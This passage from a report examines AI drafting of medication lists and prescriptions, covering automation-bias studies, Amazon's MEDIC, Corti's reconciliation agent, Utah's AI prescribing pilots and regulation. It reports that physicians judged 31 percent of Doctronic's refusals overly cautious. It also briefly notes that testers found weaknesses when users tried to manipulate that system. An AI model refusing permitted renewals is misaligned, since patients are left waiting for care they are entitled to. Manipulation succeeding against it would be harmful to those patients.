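Software could reduce the number of routine decisions by directing clinicians' attention to the doubtful lines. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each piece of advice by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

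A medication tool could use similar ratings, together with the code's own checks, to put conflicting sources and high-risk drugs first. But a green light could discourage clinicians from checking, and the outdated warfarin might well get one, because other models reading the same record would find the same active prescription. The ratings also couldn't flag a medicine missing from the list, because there would be no line to rate.

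Entering a history first is the only one of the three methods that gives the clinician a good chance of finding omissions. The pharmacist interviews the patient and saves a list of the drugs she takes before the software shows the model's draft. Ordinary code then compares the two lists, so finding an omission doesn't depend on someone noticing it. If the patient says she takes apixaban and the draft has warfarin, the screen shows that apixaban is missing from the draft and warfarin is missing from the pharmacist's list, and the pharmacist has to explain both differences.

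Studies have given mixed results on whether clinicians do better when they see the AI's advice before or after forming their own view. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) describes one experiment in which physicians diagnosed more accurately when they saw the advice afterwards. In another, veterinary radiologists did better when they saw it from the start, because those who answered first rarely changed their minds. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which both orders improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources.

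Bad advice can still mislead people who answer first, as Chanda's physicians showed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimates before seeing an AI system's. When they switched to the system's answer, they abandoned a correct judgement 38 times and corrected a wrong one 29 times. The 38 harmful changes were about 7 percent of all 560 assessments, including those where the advice was right. Time pressure did not make such changes more frequent but appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

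These experiments asked people to reconsider a judgement, whereas a medication history adds facts. A patient's statement that she takes apixaban is new evidence, and the pharmacist can settle the disagreement by calling the clinic. Independent entry is therefore more promising for reconciliation than the mixed results on diagnosis suggest. It works less well if the patient doesn't know her medicines, or if the pharmacist copies the family doctor's list and so repeats the model's mistake.

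The comparison also needs to avoid false alarms. Kim's team had 50 pharmacists check whether photographs of pills matched prescriptions, and measured their trust in the system after each decision. Trust fell most when the system wrongly objected to a drug the pharmacist had correctly accepted. A reconciliation program that flagged a brand name and its generic equivalent as a discrepancy would risk the same loss of trust.

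A sensible arrangement would combine the last two methods. The pharmacist would record at least the drug names from the interview before opening the draft, then decide separately on each difference between the two lists and each high-risk medicine, including its dose and frequency. The other lines could get a lighter check. This would save less time than approving the whole draft with a single button, but the interview is necessary anyway.

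### When a checked draft is worse than no draft

An imperfect check is better than none if the hospital is going to use the draft either way. Even pharmacists who caught only a third of the errors would leave fewer than if nobody checked, and people sometimes do much better. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent when people reviewed notes produced by speech recognition.

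But the alternative to a checked draft is often a history that a person would have taken without it. Let e be the number of errors in the drafts, d the share that the clinician detects, and u the number of errors in the histories that the clinician would otherwise have taken. The checked drafts are worse when

e(1 − d) > u, or equivalently d < 1 − u/e

If 100 drafted lists contain 50 errors, as in the earlier example, and a pharmacist who interviews every patient would leave 15, clinicians must catch at least 70 percent of the drafts' errors to match the pharmacist. If a hurried emergency doctor would otherwise write the lists and leave 100 errors, even unchecked drafts would contain fewer. This compares only the number of errors, so drafts with fewer but more dangerous errors could still do more harm.

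Draft summaries can be most useful to doctors who have just met a patient, but these doctors are also badly placed to notice what a draft leaves out. April Liang, one of the Stanford researchers, found the summaries especially helpful for complex patients whom she met shortly before discharge. One draft drew her attention to a patient's anaemia, which she needed to pass on to the primary care team.

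On a ward, pharmacists could unintentionally let the draft replace the medication history. A pharmacist may read the list aloud and ask, "Are you still taking all of these?" A patient can truthfully say yes without mentioning the ibuprofen she buys for her knee. Asking an open question before the draft appears, such as "What do you take, including anything you buy yourself?", gives her a chance to mention it.

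A hospital could watch for this by counting the medicines that staff add to the list from interviews alone, with no supporting document, before and after it introduces the tool. If that number falls sharply, staff have most likely stopped asking, since patients will still be buying over-the-counter medicines such as ibuprofen.

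## Systems in use and what is known of their errors

Pharmacies and hospitals already use language models on prescriptions, but Amazon Pharmacy's MEDIC appears to be the only such deployment with detailed published results on errors. MEDIC handles the directions for one drug at a time and does not reconcile medication lists.

### Amazon Pharmacy's MEDIC

When a prescription reaches an online pharmacy, a technician retypes the prescriber's directions in words the patient can follow, and a pharmacist checks them. Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, give the example of a technician who types "once daily" for methotrexate when the prescriber wrote "once weekly". MEDIC suggests the wording to the technician. For a direction such as "1 tab PO QD for BP", it would work roughly like this:

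1. Code applies hundreds of rewriting rules to get plain English: "1 tablet by mouth once daily for blood pressure".
2. A small language model labels the parts, such as the dose (1 tablet), the route (by mouth) and the frequency (once daily).
3. Code looks the drug up in a catalogue, adds any missing part the catalogue can supply (here the verb "take"), and puts the parts in a fixed order.

The model does not write the sentence, so it can mislabel a word but cannot make up a dose. The code also withholds the suggestion if a part contradicts the catalogue (for example, "apply" for a tablet), a part has two values, there is a dose but no verb, the frequency is missing, or a tablet or capsule has no dose. The technician then types the direction unaided.

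Pais and colleagues compared MEDIC with other models on 1,200 past prescriptions. Reviewers counted the suggestions that would have caused a near miss, an error that someone catches before it reaches the patient. T5, an older model that the team trained on 1.5 million of the pharmacy's directions, made 1.51 times as many of these errors as MEDIC (95 percent confidence interval 1.03 to 2.31). Claude 2.1, a general model from 2023, made 4.38 times as many, even when given ten examples. One of its errors was to add a bedtime dose of insulin.

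MEDIC made fewer errors than T5 only because it gave no suggestion for about a fifth of the prescriptions. On the rest, T5 made only 0.58 times as many errors as MEDIC. For every 100 errors by MEDIC, T5 made about 151, of which 58 were on prescriptions that MEDIC also attempted and 93 were on those it did not. T5 with MEDIC's stopping rules would probably have made the fewest errors. The comparison also leaves out any errors by technicians on the prescriptions that MEDIC left to them.

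Amazon then replaced an older system in its live pharmacy with MEDIC, and near misses involving directions fell by 33 percent (26 to 40). This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the pharmacy may have contributed. A near miss is counted only if a pharmacist catches it, so the number would also fall if pharmacists checked MEDIC's neat sentences less carefully. Pais and colleagues don't report how many errors reached patients, and for confidentiality they give only ratios and percentage changes, not the underlying error rates.

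MEDIC also compares what the technician types with what the prescriber wrote. In a test on 795 past errors, it flagged 95.1 percent. Pharmacists had caught all 795, so the test included none of the errors that pharmacists miss. Pais and colleagues acknowledge that live performance differed from the 95.1 percent.

None of this would help much with the 78-year-old woman's list. MEDIC could stop her weekly methotrexate from becoming daily, but it would still write correct directions for her outdated warfarin entry, and it cannot detect that apixaban is missing. It also rejects directions in which the dose of a single drug varies over the day, such as one tablet in the morning and two at bedtime. Such directions make up less than 2 percent of Amazon's total but are more prone to error.

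Other pharmacies have since taken up the idea. CVS Health, an American pharmacy chain, claims in Chain Drug Review that it uses open-source language models to interpret prescribers' directions. Amazon says that a pharmacist still reviews every prescription. No later study appears to have reported results comparable to those for MEDIC.

### What current products can write

In September 2026, OpenAI connected ChatGPT to Epic, one of the two largest hospital record systems in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*, the connection is "currently read-only" and cannot update records, place orders or message patients. A clinician can ask ChatGPT to list a patient's recent medicines, but has to make any changes in Epic.

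OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians rated responses safe in 99.1 percent of 4,363 ratings, which leaves about 39 ratings other than "safe". The ratings covered 27 uses, including medication review, but OpenAI gives no separate figure for medicines. It also doesn't say whether the physicians compared each response with the full record, which they would need to do to notice an omission.

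Corti, which sells speech and language software for healthcare, offers an agent built for medication reconciliation. Corti's *Reconcile every medication list* describes how the agent compares the lists from home, the ward and discharge, and sorts each medicine into Continue, Start, Stop, Change or Needs Clarification. The agent flags conflicts but does not choose the correct list, and the clinician settles each conflict with the patient. The customer decides how the record gets updated, so permission to write to it depends on the hospital's set-up.

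Corti publishes the agent's full instructions, which is unusual and lets readers see where they could go wrong. The instructions define Stop as a medicine that is on the home list but not on the discharge list. If a doctor forgot levothyroxine at discharge, the agent would therefore file it in the same category as a drug stopped on purpose. High-risk drugs that are missing without explanation should go under Needs Clarification instead, and the instructions name anticoagulants, insulin and several other groups, but not methotrexate or thyroid hormones.

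The summary table has a column headed "Needs clinician clarification?", where a green tick means no and a red cross means yes. A hurried reader could mistake the tick for confirmation that the medicine is right. The instructions also forbid the model to guess or to add medicines that are not in the sources. Corti's page describes no separate code that enforces these rules, though a customer could add some. The page gives no error rates.

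Script Agent, from the drug-database company First Databank (FDB), puts draft orders into the record system. According to FDB (2026), it converts speech from a clinic visit into structured prescriptions and queues them for the clinician to review and approve. In March 2026 it was still at the preview and pilot stage. The announcement gives no accuracy figures, and the 70 percent cut in documentation time it mentions is one early adopter's target, not a result.

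A queued order is safe only if the record system treats it as a draft everywhere. A hospital should check that nurses' screens, the pharmacy and the interaction checker don't treat an unapproved order as an active prescription.

### Prescribing without prior approval in Utah

No available source describes a product that writes a reconciled medication list without confirmation. The nearest cases are in Utah, where companies can test AI services without the state enforcing some of its licensing laws.

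Doctronic's system renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. A patient answers questions about side effects and changes in health, and the system recommends renewal or passes the case to a physician. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that a licensed practitioner had to authorise every request. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* described the same rule in October 2026. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* tells patients that a physician "does not need to approve each individual renewal", which describes what the agreement eventually allows more than what was happening.

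Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the rest, about six or seven of every 100 requests, the physician wanted more information. After a second physician reviewed these cases, the share of renewal recommendations that at least one physician found appropriate rose to 97 percent. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians.

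The physicians also called 31 percent of the system's refusals overly cautious, and the company's co-founder said the company could tune it to approve more. Approving more would spare some patients a delay but could let through more renewals that need further review.

A renewal starts from an old prescription, as did the constructed patient's trouble with warfarin. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the pilot partly for this reason, arguing that each refill requires a fresh assessment and that without one, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state kept the pilot but removed two drugs from it.

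August AI, which Utah approved in October, will also handle refills. It checks each request against data from Surescripts, a US electronic prescribing network, and looks for interactions and gaps in treatment. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that prescribers will at first review refills before they reach patients, and in later phases only afterwards. Of the services in Utah, this one is the closest to reconciliation because it compares a request with a second source.

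Nolla Health has permission to start new treatment, but only with eight topical acne medicines. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), a physician must check every prescription in advance for Nolla's first 100 patients. The software then prescribes for another 400 without waiting for approval, and a physician looks over those prescriptions each week. After that, a physician reviews at least 10 percent of prescriptions once a month.

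| Product | What it can write | Who confirms |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's Epic connection | Nothing in the record | The clinician makes any change in Epic |
| Corti's agent | A report on the lists | The clinician, with the patient |
| Script Agent | Draft orders | The clinician, before approval |
| Doctronic | Renewals | A practitioner, beforehand, in the current phase |
| August AI | Renewals | A prescriber, beforehand at first and later afterwards |
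| Nolla | New prescriptions for acne | A physician, beforehand for 100 patients, then afterwards |

A later review can improve the software, but the patient may already have used the medicine. The likely harm from an acne cream is redness or peeling, but a week of daily methotrexate could kill a patient, so Nolla's review schedule would be a poor model for a hospital medication list.

### What hospitals report

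Large American health systems were still cautious about agents in February 2026, when executives at four of them spoke to Becker's Hospital Review. Intermountain Health, a 33-hospital system, used agents to sort IT support requests, answer staff questions and reschedule appointments. Northwestern Medicine's Eric Shelley said that high-stakes clinical work was "still in the first inning". Mass General Brigham had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents. HonorHealth used agents to follow up with patients after discharge and prepare them for surgery, but had not extended them to other departments.

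Four interviews are too few to generalize from, and the situation is changing. In October, Intermountain and University of Utah Health signed agreements with the state to test AI tools and report their findings, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

Model-written text also enters records through software that executives may not count as an agent. Hospitals across the United States use tools that draft notes from recorded visits, like the one in the Davis pilot. HealthDay (2026) describes a study for the Veterans Health Administration in which 11 such products wrote worse notes than people did across five simulated visits. The researchers were especially concerned about omissions. If a note leaves out a patient's remark that she has stopped taking a drug, a pharmacist or agent who later builds her medication history from that note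 will miss it.

### How an error would come to light

Hospitals in the United States have a new place to report these errors. In August 2026, the patient-safety organisation ECRI extended its reporting network to cover AI, according to Taylor's *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (2026). No published incident appears to involve a model-drafted reconciliation list that led to a wrong order. The closest is the London case described earlier, in which an AI summary invented diagnoses and medicines for a healthy man.

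A lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, because staff must notice an error, trace it to the tool, and report it before anyone outside the hospital hears of it. Suppose, using invented figures, that drafting tools leave 1,000 errors in confirmed lists. If staff notice 30 percent of them, trace a fifth of those to the tool, and report half of what they trace, the reporting network receives 30 reports. A hospital that notices and traces errors well could easily send more reports than one with a worse tool.

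Omissions are the errors least likely to be noticed. If the woman without apixaban has a stroke, her doctors may attribute it to her atrial fibrillation, which would be only part of the explanation. Errors are also hard to trace, because a confirmed entry looks like the clinician's own decision. In Utah, each of Nolla's prescriptions will carry a clinician's name even though no clinician wrote it.

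Companies and researchers also keep some relevant facts private. Amazon withheld MEDIC's error rates, and the researchers who ran the veterans' study did not name the 11 products, citing "contractual reasons". Even a full count of incidents would not give an error rate unless the maker also published how many lists its tool had drafted.

Official monitoring has similar limits. About three months into the Doctronic pilot, Utah's AI office had received no reports of serious incidents from the company or the public. But even if a pilot covers 250 patients without a serious incident, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2 percent. The office said it was too early for firm conclusions and noted that outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users tried to manipulate the system.

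Near misses are a better source of data on errors than injuries because there are more of them. During MEDIC's trial, Amazon queued a prescription for human review whenever a technician rejected or heavily edited a suggestion, or a pharmacist sent back one that the technician had accepted. Specialists periodically reviewed the queue and corrected the drug catalogue or the training data. A hospital could do the same with every line a pharmacist changes in a drafted medication list.

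### Rules on confirmation

In the United States, the clearest requirement for a human decision comes from state rules, which normally let only licensed clinicians prescribe. Utah's pilots exist because the state agreed not to enforce some of those rules. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, declined to comment on Doctronic and said the matter was outside its remit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. A former FDA chief counsel thought the agency might defer to the state or step in later.

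The federal 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, and FDA guidance interprets the conditions for this exclusion. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. A drafted list that links every line to its source has a stronger case for meeting this condition. But the condition requires only that clinicians be able to review the basis, so meeting it doesn't show that they do. An app that sends prescriptions without a clinician would be hard to fit under the exclusion.

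A proposal from the US health department would loosen the rules for health record systems. HealthDay reported in May 2026 that the proposal, which was not yet final, would drop requirements for developers to test their designs on doctors and nurses and to provide "model cards" that tell clinicians how an AI tool was built and tested. Leigh Burchell of the record supplier Altera, however, thinks companies would still have to do the tests but would not have to report the results.

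Supporters argue that the old rules burden developers and hold back competition, and the government says that few clinicians used the model cards. The American Hospital Association wants to keep the cards. For medication lists, the user tests probably matter more than the cards. Raj Ratwani, who studies how people use medical software, describes ordering screens that offer 30 versions of Tylenol, a brand of paracetamol. Testing with pharmacists would also let a developer find out whether they misread Corti's green tick or miss "daily" beside methotrexate.

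The European Union's AI Act will go further by requiring makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias and override the output. The EU has postponed these duties, so for now a European hospital that buys a drafting tool would have to write such requirements into the contract itself.
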